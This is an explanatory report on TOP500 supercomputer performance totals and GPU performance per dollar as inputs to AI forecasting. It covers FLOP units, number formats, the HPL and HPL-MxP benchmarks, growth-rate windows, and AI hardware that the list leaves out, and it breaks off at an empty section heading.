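# TOP500 Supercomputer Totals and GPU Performance per Dollar as Inputs to AI Forecasts

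## Operations, number formats and growth rates

Forecasters often use two public data series to estimate how much computing power artificial intelligence (AI) will have. One is the combined speed of the machines on the TOP500 list, a ranking of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers that comes out every June and November. The other is the computing speed per dollar of the best available graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip developers use to train and run most AI models.

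Both series appeal to forecasters largely for practical reasons. They are public, numerical and updated on a known schedule, and predictions about them are easy to score, though neither measures AI itself. TOP500 (2026) published the latest edition of the list, the 68th, on 16 November 2026. Tom's Hardware, in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, gave the list's total as 19.57 exaFLOP/s, or 19.57 billion billion arithmetic operations a second. For GPUs, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) provides a chart, updated yearly, based on the research group Epoch AI's database of AI chips.

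On Metaculus, where users submit probability forecasts, the question *What will be the sum of the performance (in exaFLOPS)* has resolved for three dates, at 2.8, 3.04 and 4.86 exaFLOP/s. A companion question, *What will be the average top price performance*, covers the best GPU's graphics benchmark score per dollar and resolved at 40.8 for one date. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a larger set of AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. The questions on computing power covered both GPU performance per dollar and the TOP500 total (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*).

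### An amount and a rate

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers stored as significant digits plus an exponent that places the point. Amounts of computation are measured in FLOP, and computing speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The usual prefixes are tera (10¹²), peta (10¹⁵) and exa (10¹⁸). A machine that runs at 1 exaFLOP/s for a day performs 10¹⁸ × 86,400, or about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP.

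"FLOPs" can mean either a number of operations or a rate per second, and confusing the two can cause large errors. Commenters on the forum post *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"* criticized a comparison between the human brain and the language model GPT-3 that had mixed up the units. GPT-3 cannot have needed 10²³ FLOP/s, since the fastest supercomputer of the time managed about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The figure makes sense as a number of operations, because a machine running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would perform 10²³ FLOP in 100,000 seconds, a little over a day.

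A speed can also be theoretical or achieved. The theoretical figure is the number of arithmetic units on a chip multiplied by the operations each can perform per clock cycle and the number of cycles per second. Real programs run slower because the units sometimes wait for data from memory or other chips. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of the list, reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s on the list's benchmark, about 80% of its theoretical 2.736. Utilisation, the share of theoretical speed that a real workload achieves, is typically lower for large AI training runs, at 30–50% according to Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*.

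The TOP500 total is the sum of achieved speeds, whereas studies of GPU progress often start from theoretical ones. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, used the manufacturer's maximum speed because no single benchmark covers every chip from 2007 to 2025. This measure is consistent across the years but overstates the speed a buyer gets.

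### Number formats

A speed in FLOP/s means little without the number format, which sets how many bits (zeros or ones) a chip uses for each number. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits determine how large or small the number can be, and the mantissa bits determine how many significant digits it keeps.

| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Significant decimal digits (approx.) |
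|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 (double precision) | 64 | 11 | 52 | 16 |
| FP32 (single precision) | 32 | 8 | 23 | 7 |
| FP16 (half precision) | 16 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| BF16 (a 16-bit variant from Google) | 16 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| FP8 (two variants) | 8 | 4 or 5 | 3 or 2 | 1 |

Shorter numbers take less memory and simpler circuits. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the rule of thumb that halving the bits usually doubles the speed. FP64 is slower than this rule predicts, because Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, now devotes little chip area to it. According to figures collected in *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024), FP16 matrix arithmetic ran 16 times as fast as the best FP64 arithmetic on Nvidia's V100 and A100 chips. On the newer B200, FP16 runs at 2,250 teraFLOP/s and FP64 at 40, a ratio of 56.

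Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, timed FP64 matrix multiplication at about 36 teraFLOP/s on a B200 and 1.1 teraFLOP/s on its successor, the GB300. A new chip generation can therefore be much better for AI but much slower at FP64.

Simulations usually need FP64 because rounding errors build up. A model of the weather or of a reactor core advances in many small time steps, each starting from the rounded result of the one before. It may also subtract nearly equal quantities, which cancels the leading digits and leaves mostly rounding error. FP64 has 16 digits, so a calculation can lose several and still give a usable answer, which is not possible in a format with only three. Agullo, Anzt and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* that for decades computational scientists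 took FP32 and FP64 as their baseline and used higher precision only in exceptional cases.

Some researchers now dispute that the chip itself has to supply FP64. Software can split each long number into several short ones, multiply the pieces on fast low-precision circuits and reassemble the result. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) argues that this emulation lets scientists use cheap AI hardware without giving up accuracy. Świrydowicz and colleagues counter that it works only for large, dense matrix multiplications, and that ten of the eleven scientific applications and benchmarks they profiled do not depend mainly on those. They have a commercial interest, since they work for AMD, which is preparing a chip with strong native FP64. But their workload measurements are the more specific evidence, and Matsuoka accepts that programmers must check the error bounds on real application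 inputs.

AI training tolerates more rounding error. A neural network learns through very many small adjustments to its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and each adjustment is already a noisy estimate because it comes from a small sample of the data. A little extra noise from rounding does limited harm as long as it is unbiased, meaning that the errors fall equally in both directions. Biased errors can accumulate over a long run, and much of the engineering in low-precision training aims to prevent this.

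Developers have adopted lower-precision formats as hardware allowed. FP32 was typical before 2019. In *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), Epoch AI traced the shift to FP16 and then BF16 across 272 models whose format it could identify. Each format was used in half of new models by about its third year and became the default within five years. In May 2025, Epoch AI wrote that FP8 training was just emerging and would likely be standard by around 2028, and that 4-bit training might follow.

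The later step, to 4-bit formats, came quickly. Nvidia (2026), in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, reported pre-training a model with 550 billion parameters (weights) in a 4-bit format on 20 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Its training error stayed within about 0.4% of what BF16 gave in comparison runs. Nvidia kept the last 15% of the network, and some other parts, in higher precision. This seems to be necessary for now, since training broke down after about 300 billion tokens when Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, put every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model into 4 bits.

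### What a GPU does

Engineers first built GPUs to draw three-dimensional graphics, which requires repeating the same simple calculation for millions of pixels. A GPU has hundreds or thousands of cores that work at the same time. A central processing unit (CPU) has a few faster cores and suits tasks where each step depends on the last.

Neural networks fit this design well. Each layer multiplies a list of input numbers by a table of weights and adds up the products. The outputs of a layer don't depend on one another, so the cores can compute them all at once. A layer with N inputs and M outputs takes about 2 × N × M FLOP per token, one multiplication and one addition per weight. With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that comes to 8.4 million FLOP.

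In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, circuits dedicated to multiplying small matrices. Each first-version Tensor Core could multiply two 4×4 matrices of FP16 numbers and add a third matrix in one clock cycle, a calculation that takes 64 multiply-and-add steps. Epoch AI finds that FP16 on Tensor Cores is on average about 11 times as fast as ordinary FP32. Other companies make processors for the same kind of arithmetic, such as Google's TPU, and the term "AI chip" covers these as well as GPUs.

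### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Developers rarely publish it, so outsiders estimate it in one of two ways.

The first starts from hardware: number of chips × time × theoretical speed per chip × utilisation. Epoch AI works through the case of ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI whose largest version took roughly 2,500 days of V100 time. A V100 has a theoretical FP16 speed of 125 teraFLOP/s, and Epoch AI assumes 30% utilisation:

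2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The second method counts the operations directly. Running a token forward through the network takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and working backwards to find the adjustments takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Nemotron 3 Ultra activates 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token, so its pre-training on 20 trillion tokens took roughly 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion, or 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

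Epoch AI treats even its most confident estimates of training compute as accurate only to within a factor of three, and those based on second-hand reports, such as the one for GPT-4, to within a factor of about 30. It also counts all operations equally, so a 4-bit multiplication adds as much to the total as a 32-bit one. For this reason, Agullo and colleagues would like their field to stop quoting bare FLOP/s figures.

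It has also become less clear which operations to count in a model's training compute. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) made up 90–99% of training compute, according to a joint article by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI. Developers now use substantial compute for later phases, such as training a model to reason, and for generating synthetic data.

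### Converting growth rates

Both series have tended to grow by a roughly constant percentage each year, and authors report that growth in different units. Let g be the annual growth factor, so that 49% a year means g = 1.49. Then:

- doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln g
- orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year = log₁₀ g

For g = 1.49, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.399, or 1.74 years. The same growth is 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, or a tenfold increase every 5.8 years. Raising 2 to the power of one over the doubling time converts it back to g, so 2^(1/1.74) gives 1.49.

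| Annual growth | Doubling time (years) | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 2.3 | 0.13 | 22-fold |
| 41% | 2.0 | 0.15 | 32-fold |
| 49% | 1.7 | 0.17 | 54-fold |
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.28 | 625-fold |

The top row matches Epoch AI's rate for the 16-bit speed of AI hardware. The bottom row is "Huang's law", Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, which Epoch AI converts to a doubling time of about 1.1 years. Over a decade, a doubling time of 1.7 years yields two and a half times as much growth as one of 2.3 years, so any forecast that runs to 2035 or 2040 is very sensitive to the rate it uses.

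### From hardware to AI

TOP500 totals and GPU performance per dollar are useful to an AI forecaster only if better hardware makes more training compute affordable and more compute makes AI more capable. The first step is mostly arithmetic. If a dollar buys twice the speed, the same budget pays for twice the operations, provided that utilisation and the life of the chips stay the same. Our World in Data makes this connection in its notes to the GPU chart, observing that the cost of training AI systems has fallen as performance per dollar has risen.

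Inferring capability from compute relies on an empirical claim about how neural networks behave. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* states that models trained on more compute perform better and have more advanced capabilities. It cites two studies of language models, by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022.

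## What the TOP500 total measures and how it has grown

The TOP500 list began as an attempt to count supercomputers. In the mid-1980s Hans Meuer of the University of Mannheim started an annual supercomputing conference, where he presented statistics on how many supercomputers existed, who made them and where they were. At first it was obvious which machines counted as supercomputers, but by the end of the decade manufacturers were selling so many designs, of such different sizes, that a simple count meant little. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), who compiled the list, describe in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* how they replaced the count with a ranking of fixed length. They chose 500 places because earlier studies suggested that they could find at least that many qualifying machines. The cut-off has no technical meaning, and the total excludes all machines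 ranked below 500th.

The first TOP500 list came out in June 1993. A machine needs a measured speed on the High Performance Linpack (HPL) benchmark to qualify. The compilers refused estimates because these were often outlandish, and some were for machines that did not work reliably or did not exist. However, *Green HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2024) points out that submitters measure and report their own results with almost no independent checks, and that many powerful machines are missing because their owners choose not to take part.

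### The benchmark

HPL measures how long a machine takes to solve a dense system of n linear equations with n unknowns. In a dense system, practically every unknown appears in every equation, so the machine has to store n² coefficients, each as an FP64 number.

The method is a version of the elimination that schools teach for two or three equations. The machine uses one equation to remove an unknown from all the others, then repeats this on the smaller system that remains. Before each step it swaps equations to divide by the largest available coefficient, which keeps rounding errors small. MathWorks' *The LINPACK Benchmark* calls this LU factorisation with row partial pivoting.

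Removing one unknown from a system of k equations means updating about k² coefficients, with one multiplication and one subtraction for each, or 2k² operations. Adding these up from k = n down to k = 1 gives about (2/3)n³, so doubling n makes the job eight times as large. TOP500 calculates the number of operations from n, rather than counting them during the run, and divides by the running time to get the speed. The highest speed measured this way is the machine's Rmax.

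LineShine, the Chinese machine at No. 1, shows the scale involved. Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) list an n of 37,647,359 for it and an Rmax of 2.198 exaFLOP/s. From these two numbers:

operations ≈ (2/3) × 37,647,359³ ≈ 3.56 × 10²²

running time ≈ 3.56 × 10²² / (2.198 × 10¹⁸ per second) ≈ 16,200 seconds, or about 4.5 hours

At 8 bytes per coefficient, the equations alone fill about 11 petabytes of memory. The same calculation gives a run of about 1.6 hours for El Capitan, the American machine at No. 2, and about 4 hours for Japan's Fugaku. Rmax is therefore a speed that a machine sustained for hours on a single problem.

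The TOP500's compilers picked Linpack mainly because it had by far the most published results in the early 1990s. Its closest rival, the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, had enough results to rank at most 40% of the machines. Linpack also lets the submitter adjust the problem size, n, to suit the machine, so the same test works on very small and very large systems.

Because the number of operations comes from a formula, an algorithm that needed fewer operations would still get credit for the full (2/3)n³, so the rules forbid such algorithms. Strohmaier and colleagues accept that their list therefore cannot show how much algorithms have improved. The total measures hardware and the skill of the engineers who tune HPL to run on it.

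HPL also favours machines that are fast at arithmetic over those that are good at moving data. On HPL, LineShine performed about 25 million operations for every coefficient it stored, so its processors seldom had to wait for memory. Many scientific programs do far less arithmetic on each number they fetch. TOP500 also publishes results for HPCG, a companion benchmark that resembles these programs more closely. In TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), LineShine has an HPCG speed of 22 petaFLOP/s, which is 1% of its Rmax, compared with 3.6% for Fugaku.

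To test whether growth in HPL speed reflects growth in real applications, Strohmaier and colleagues compared each year's No. 1 machine with the winner of the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for the performance of real scientific applications. Between 1993 and 2014, the HPL speed of the No. 1 machines grew by 89% a year and the speed of the prize-winning applications grew by 85%. The applications ran at about half the No. 1 machine's HPL speed on average, and this ratio changed little over the two decades. This is good evidence that HPL accurately tracks growth in the speed of arithmetic-heavy programs tuned by experts, even though it overstates the speed itself.

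Performance has grown more slowly on work that depends on moving data. Benhari and colleagues compared HPL with Graph500, which ranks machines by how fast they search large networks of connected points. From 2018 to 2022, the performance of the top 15 machines on each list grew by a factor of 4.75 on HPL but only 1.76 on Graph500's main search test.

### Rmax, Rpeak and the total

The TOP500 total is the sum of the 500 Rmax values in one edition. News reports often instead quote the speed of the No. 1 machine or the entry threshold, which is the speed of the No. 500 machine. These figures have grown at different rates since the first edition, and TOP500 (2018) gives their starting values.

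| Measure | June 1993 | November 2026 | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of all 500 machines | 1.17 teraFLOP/s | 19.57 exaFLOP/s | 64% |
| No. 1 machine | 59.7 gigaFLOP/s | 2.198 exaFLOP/s | 68% |
| No. 500 machine | 0.42 gigaFLOP/s | 2.857 petaFLOP/s | 60% |

Because small differences in annual growth rates compound over 33 years, the fastest machine is now about 770 times as fast as the slowest on the list, up from about 140 times in 1993. If all 500 machines ran at the entry threshold, they would total 1.43 exaFLOP/s, or 7% of the actual total. The ten fastest machines account for half of the actual total, or 9.86 exaFLOP/s.

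The total does not use Rpeak, the theoretical maximum that submitters calculate from the processors' advertised clock rate. Among the leading machines, the ratio of Rmax to Rpeak ranges from 45% for Maximus-02, a system in Buffalo, New York, to 82% for Fugaku. El Capitan's Rpeak of 2.821 exaFLOP/s is higher than LineShine's and would put it first in a ranking by Rpeak, but it reached only 64% of that figure on HPL.

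Benhari and colleagues also find that the average ratio across the list has fallen somewhat. They blame the growing complexity of machines that combine CPUs with GPUs, which are harder to program well. A sum of Rpeak values would therefore have grown slightly faster than the TOP500 total.

### How the total changes from one edition to the next

Each new machine pushes the slowest one off the list, so the total rises by the difference in their performance. Most new machines add very little. One with 10 petaFLOP/s would raise the November 2026 total by less than 0.04%, while one with 2 exaFLOP/s would raise it by 10%.

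Existing machines can also add to the total. Fugaku went from 416 to 442 petaFLOP/s within six months after its operators added hardware (TOP500, 2020). TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) lists a new measurement of exactly 1 exaFLOP/s for Germany's JUPITER Booster, submitted after engineers finished installing the machine. A machine that nobody upgrades keeps its old Rmax and counts in full until faster machines push it off the list.

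Growth in the total therefore depends on how fast chips are, how many of them buyers put into each machine, how soon buyers replace old machines, and whether owners of new ones submit results. Only faster chips are hardware progress in the usual sense, while the other factors reflect budgets, electricity supply and owners' willingness to take part.

Turnover on the list has fallen. Until about 2012, an average of 190 of the 500 machines were new in each edition. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC*, count only about 100 new machines a year since 2020, or 50 per edition. Slower turnover means that the list contains more old technology and that its total lags further behind the best hardware on sale.

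### The slowdown

The total grew very fast for its first two decades. The Register's *Top500* (2013) reported a rise from 123 petaFLOP/s in June 2012 to 223 in June 2013, an increase of 81%. By June 2014 the total had risen only another 23%, to 274 petaFLOP/s. TOP500's *Highlights* (2014) noted that growth had slowed and that turnover in the list was the lowest in two decades.

Growth had already slowed at the bottom of the list five years earlier. The entry threshold fell slightly short of its long-term curve in June 2008 and then flattened, according to The Next Platform (2019). A series of very large machines kept the total on its old path until June 2013. When few more followed, the list's compilers said growth across the list was at a historical low (The Register, 2014).

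Published growth rates for the two periods differ a little because they refer to different lines on the chart. Strohmaier and colleagues found growth of 91% a year up to 2008 and, for the No. 500 machine, 55% a year after that. Data Center Knowledge quotes Strohmaier as saying the earlier rate was about 80%. The total grew 84% a year from June 1993 to June 2013 and 40% a year from then until November 2026. At these rates, the total would grow about 440-fold in a decade in the first period and about 28-fold in the second.

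The compilers' 2015 analysis is the most careful attempt to find the cause. They took the new machines in each edition that had no GPUs or other special processors, and split each machine's speed into the number of processors and the speed of each processor.

| Factor | Growth a year up to 2008 | Growth a year after 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors per machine | 29% | 7% |
| Speed per processor | 45% | 45% |
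| Both together | 87% | 55% |

The two factors multiply, so 1.29 × 1.45 gives 1.87, close to the 1.91 that the compilers measured for the whole list up to 2008. For the later period, 1.07 × 1.45 gives 1.55, which matches the measured growth of the No. 500 machine. By these figures, processors kept improving at the same pace, and growth slowed because buyers added them more slowly. A weakness of the analysis is that it leaves out machines with GPUs, which have since become the majority of the list.

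Strohmaier's 2019 explanation starts with the breakdown of Dennard scaling. Engineers had long relied on this rule, under which smaller transistors can switch faster without making the chip use more power. It broke down between about 2005 and 2007, when current leaking through very small transistors began to overheat the chips. Clock speeds stopped rising, so manufacturers added more cores, which help only programs that can divide up their work.

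Strohmaier thinks that different buyers reacted at different times. Companies own many of the machines in the lower ranks and care most about value for money, so they postponed purchases or bought smaller systems almost immediately. Government laboratories have fairly steady budgets, so they could save for an extra year or two and then buy a larger machine. This kept the total growing until about 2013, when they could not wait any longer between purchases.

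This seems at odds with the 2015 finding that speed per processor never slowed. Both can be true if extra cores kept raising HPL results but did less for buyers' own programs, giving them less reason to buy. That would also explain why the threshold flattened five years before the total did. But this explanation was made after the fact and relies on assumptions about purchasing that Strohmaier inferred from the list itself.

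At the time, some also blamed the slowdown on the recession that began in 2007, but the slowdown lasted much longer. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, found no definitive cause but considered electricity a major factor. The highest power use of any machine on the list had risen about ninefold in ten years, and an owner who reaches the limit of a building's power supply has to build a larger facility or wait for more efficient chips. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* suggests that some buyers waited for others to try the first machines above 1 exaFLOP/s. It treats this as a secondary cause because growth began to slow in 2008, long before such machines were near.

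Whether the list's growth since 2013 has kept up with Moore's law depends on how the law is defined. Moore's law strictly concerns the number of transistors on a chip, but authors often apply it to speed. Strohmaier and colleagues take it to mean growth of 59% a year, and the list has grown well below that rate since 2013. Benhari and colleagues use a doubling every two years, or 41% a year, and concluded in 2025 that the list has followed Moore's law exactly since the 2013 break in its growth.

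Their 2024 paper also gives an average doubling time of 1.87 years for Rmax, or 1.45-fold growth a year. The paper plots both the No. 1 machine and the average of the list, and does not clearly tie the figure to either. The figure cannot describe the No. 1 machine over the whole period, because the top speed rose from 59.7 gigaFLOP/s in 1993 to Frontier's 1.194 exaFLOP/s in 2023, doubling every 1.25 years. It is much closer to the pace since 2013, when China's Tianhe-2 led the list with 33.9 petaFLOP/s. From Tianhe-2 to Frontier, the top speed grew about 1.41-fold a year.

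### Growth since 2020

The total has grown almost ninefold since June 2020.

| Edition | Total (exaFLOP/s) | No. 1 machine |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 2.22 | Fugaku |
| November 2020 | 2.43 | Fugaku |
| June 2021 | 2.80 | Fugaku |
| November 2021 | 3.04 | Fugaku |
| November 2022 | 4.86 | Frontier |
| June 2024 | 8.21 | Frontier |
| November 2025 | 14.99 | El Capitan |
| June 2026 | 18.74 | LineShine |
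| November 2026 | 19.57 | LineShine |

The annual growth factor between two totals is the later total divided by the earlier one, raised to the power of one over the number of years between them. From November 2021 to November 2026, for example, the total grew by a factor of 19.57 / 3.04 = 6.44, which is 6.44^(1/5) = 1.45 per year, or 45% annual growth. Other periods give quite different rates.

| Window | Growth a year | Doubling time (years) |
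|---|---|---|
| June 1993 – November 2026 | 64% | 1.4 |
| June 2013 – November 2026 | 40% | 2.1 |
| November 2020 – November 2026 | 42% | 2.0 |
| November 2021 – November 2026 | 45% | 1.9 |
| June 2024 – June 2026 | 51% | 1.7 |
| November 2020 – November 2021 | 25% | 3.1 |
| November 2021 – November 2022 | 60% | 1.5 |
| November 2025 – November 2026 | 31% | 2.6 |

Windows of five years or more that start after the slowdown give fairly consistent growth rates of 40–45% a year. Growth in single years ranges from 25% to 60%, largely because of when the largest machines join the list. Frontier joined in 2022 with more than 1 exaFLOP/s, which was over half of that year's increase. The average rate since 1993 is a poor guide to current growth because it includes the much faster growth before the slowdown.

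The choice of window greatly affects a long forecast. Starting from 19.57 exaFLOP/s, the total would reach about 280 exaFLOP/s after ten years at the latest one-year growth rate, or about 1,200 exaFLOP/s at the rate from June 2024 to June 2026. A forecaster who wants the underlying trend should use a window of at least five years and check whether a very large machine entered the list just before the window's start or end.

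From November 2020 to November 2026, the performance needed to enter the list rose from 1.32 to 2.857 petaFLOP/s, or 14% a year, while the total grew 42% a year. Most of the recent growth has come from machines near the top, so the total is a poor guide to what a typical supercomputer centre can afford.

### LineShine and the editions of 2026

A single new machine can account for much of the total's growth. In June 2026, the total was 3.75 exaFLOP/s, or 25%, higher than in the previous November. LineShine, which was new to the list, added 2.198 exaFLOP/s, equal to about 59% of the net rise. Without it, the total would have grown by 10%. HPC7, a new machine at the Italian energy company Eni, entered at No. 6 with 571.5 petaFLOP/s, equal to another 15% of the rise.

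LineShine's addition to the list also depended on a decision to submit it. TOP500's data file gives the machine's year as 2025, but the total includes a machine only after someone submits a result. If the owners had not submitted one, the total would have been 2.2 exaFLOP/s lower even though the world's computing power was the same.

Only 27 machines on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest in any edition. ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) implies that about 47 were new three years earlier. None of the ten fastest machines changed position or speed. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the list's compilers link the shortage of new machines to AI companies' demand for hardware.

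The total rose by 4.4%, from 18.74 to 19.57 exaFLOP/s. Two such rises in a row would add about 9% in a year, far below any annual rate in the table above. Two machines new to the list have a combined speed equal to about two-thirds of the net rise. South Korea's Hangang entered at No. 12 with 342.6 petaFLOP/s, and Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, entered at No. 14 with 220.79 petaFLOP/s, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026).

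With no new very large machine at the top, the total grew more slowly than parts of the list that hardly affect it. Tom's Hardware reports that the entry threshold rose by 7.3% and the speed of the No. 50 machine by 12%, from 49.85 to 55.81 petaFLOP/s. One edition of slow growth is little evidence of a new trend, since the total rose by 25% in the previous edition and a single machine of LineShine's size would add 11%.

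## How much AI hardware the TOP500 total leaves out

The TOP500 total understates the world's AI computing power for two reasons. Most owners of AI hardware never submit it to the list, and the list's benchmark, HPL, measures performance in FP64, a number format that AI developers do not use for training. Because of the format, the total would still be too low even if every company submitted its machines.

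### Why companies stay away

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that cloud companies, which own many of the largest AI machines, have little reason to submit them to the TOP500. Running the HPL benchmark ties up a machine and engineers that could otherwise be training AI models or serving customers. A company that wants publicity can instead write a blog post about its new machine and stay vague about the rest so that competitors learn less.

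In June 2025 the list contained none of the machines that xAI and OpenAI used, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500*. The largest known AI machine at the time was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Eagle, a Microsoft cloud machine that is on the list, gives a rough idea of how Colossus would have scored. Eagle's theoretical 8-bit speed of 29 exaFLOP/s corresponds to about 14,600 H100s, and its HPL speed is 561.2 petaFLOP/s:

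561.2 petaFLOP/s ÷ 14,600 chips ≈ 38 teraFLOP/s per chip

200,000 chips × 38 teraFLOP/s ≈ 7.7 exaFLOP/s

That is 3.5 times the speed of LineShine, the No. 1 machine in November 2026. Colossus would probably have fallen short of that figure, since very large machines are harder to use fully, but it would still have led the list easily.

Eagle contains only 2–3% of Microsoft's H100s, based on an estimate by Pilz and colleagues that the company had between 475,000 and 855,000 of them at the end of 2024.

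According to ServeTheHome, interest in the TOP500 among submitters in general had been waning for years by 2023. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* focuses on the new machines in each edition because they give a better idea of what buyers are doing now than the full list of 500 machines whose owners happened to submit results.

### China's withdrawal and the return of one machine

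China had 227 of the 500 machines in November 2019, according to CDRinfo, almost twice as many as the United States. In 2022 Chinese owners stopped submitting new machines. Pilz and colleagues think the owners wanted to avoid American attention. News of a Chinese supercomputer had often led to sanctions, and the US government had put the manufacturer Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centres on its trade blacklist.

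China is known to have several exaFLOP/s-class machines that are not on the TOP500, according to insideHPC (2025). One is Sunway OceanLight, which Pilz and colleagues rank as the world's leading AI supercomputer in June 2021, when Japan's Fugaku was No. 1 on the TOP500. They also cite estimates from the market research firm IDC that put China's total 16-bit computing power at 75 exaFLOP/s in 2020 and 725 exaFLOP/s in 2024. China's AI hardware therefore grew almost tenfold while its owners were withdrawing from the list.

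LineShine's debut in June 2026 did not reverse this. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) counts 30 Chinese machines in that edition. Five months later there were 18, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). At least one Chinese machine was new in November, a China Telecom cloud system with Chinese processors and accelerators (ServerNews, 2026). If these counts are consistent, about 13 of the 27 machines that dropped off the list in November were Chinese. One would expect this if the Chinese entries are mostly old machines whose replacements nobody submits. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the list's organisers confirmed they had received no submission for any other big Chinese system.

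LineShine may also be a special case. The Ukrainian magazine Computer Review (2026) cites media reports that its developers had no state funding and so could submit it without further approval, while Chinese machines that are probably faster remain unlisted. The claim deserves some caution because it is second-hand and the machine is in a national supercomputing centre. If the claim is true, LineShine's listing is weak evidence about whether other Chinese owners will submit their machines.

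China's return to the list mostly adds risk for forecasters, because the country has finished machines that could enter the list at any time. Submitting two or three of them together could raise the total by more than a normal year's growth, even if no new chips were installed.

### FP64 scores and AI speed

HPL was once a fair guide to a machine's speed in other number formats, because chips that were fast in FP64 were usually fast in FP32 and FP16 too. According to Pilz and colleagues, this changed with the arrival of Tensor Cores and similar circuits, which sped up low-precision arithmetic far more than FP64. Two machines with similar HPL scores can now differ greatly in how useful they are for AI.

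Pilz and colleagues give the example of Eagle, which uses H100s, and Fugaku, which has only CPUs and no chips designed for low-precision work. A newer example is Lux, the Oak Ridge machine that joined the list in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) reports that Lux has over 4,000 of AMD's MI355X GPUs and a theoretical FP8 speed of 20 exaFLOP/s.

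| Machine | HPL speed (exaFLOP/s) | Theoretical 8-bit speed (exaFLOP/s) | 8-bit speed ÷ HPL speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku | 0.442 | 4.3 | 10 |
| Eagle | 0.561 | 29 | 52 |
| Lux | 0.221 | 20 | 91 |

Eagle is only 27% faster than Fugaku on HPL but almost seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. Lux is half as fast as Fugaku on HPL but more than four times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. Adding Lux to the list raised the total by about 1%, although the US government and AMD built the machine mainly for AI research.

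The last column compares a theoretical speed with a measured one, which exaggerates the gap somewhat. On HPL, Lux reached 70% of its theoretical FP64 speed of 317 petaFLOP/s. The ratio of the two theoretical speeds is still 63.

### HPL-MxP

A companion benchmark, HPL-MxP, partly corrects for the number format. The machine again has to solve a dense system of equations, Ax = b, to FP64 accuracy, but it may do most of the work in shorter formats:

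1. It factorises the matrix A in a format such as FP16, which takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and uses the factors to find a rough solution x.
2. It calculates the remaining error, r = b − Ax, in FP64.
3. It uses the low-precision factors to estimate a correction, adds this to x, and repeats from step 2 until the answer is accurate enough.

Each round of correction takes only about n² operations, so on a large system nearly all the work happens in step 1, at low-precision speed. The score is HPL's usual operation count divided by the total running time. Dividing it by the machine's ordinary HPL speed shows how much the machine gains from its low-precision circuits. TOP500 published these results in June 2026:

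| Machine | HPL (exaFLOP/s) | HPL-MxP (exaFLOP/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2× |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5× |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4× |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6× |

LineShine leads on HPL but comes fourth on HPL-MxP. It runs entirely on CPUs, so it has no separate accelerators to speed up the factorisation. SoftBank's CHIE-4, in Japan, has the largest gain in the ranking, 24.4×.

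LineShine added more than twice Aurora's HPL speed to the TOP500 total, but Aurora is 46% faster when both can use lower-precision number formats. The June 2026 jump in the total reflected real growth in FP64 computing but greatly overstated the growth in hardware suited to AI.

HPL-MxP still measures equation solving, and a machine can do well on it without the memory or network that a large training run needs. MLPerf is closer to AI training because it times the training of standard AI models. Pilz and colleagues note that few owners have adopted either benchmark, so neither could replace the TOP500 total as a measure over time.

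### A dataset of AI supercomputers

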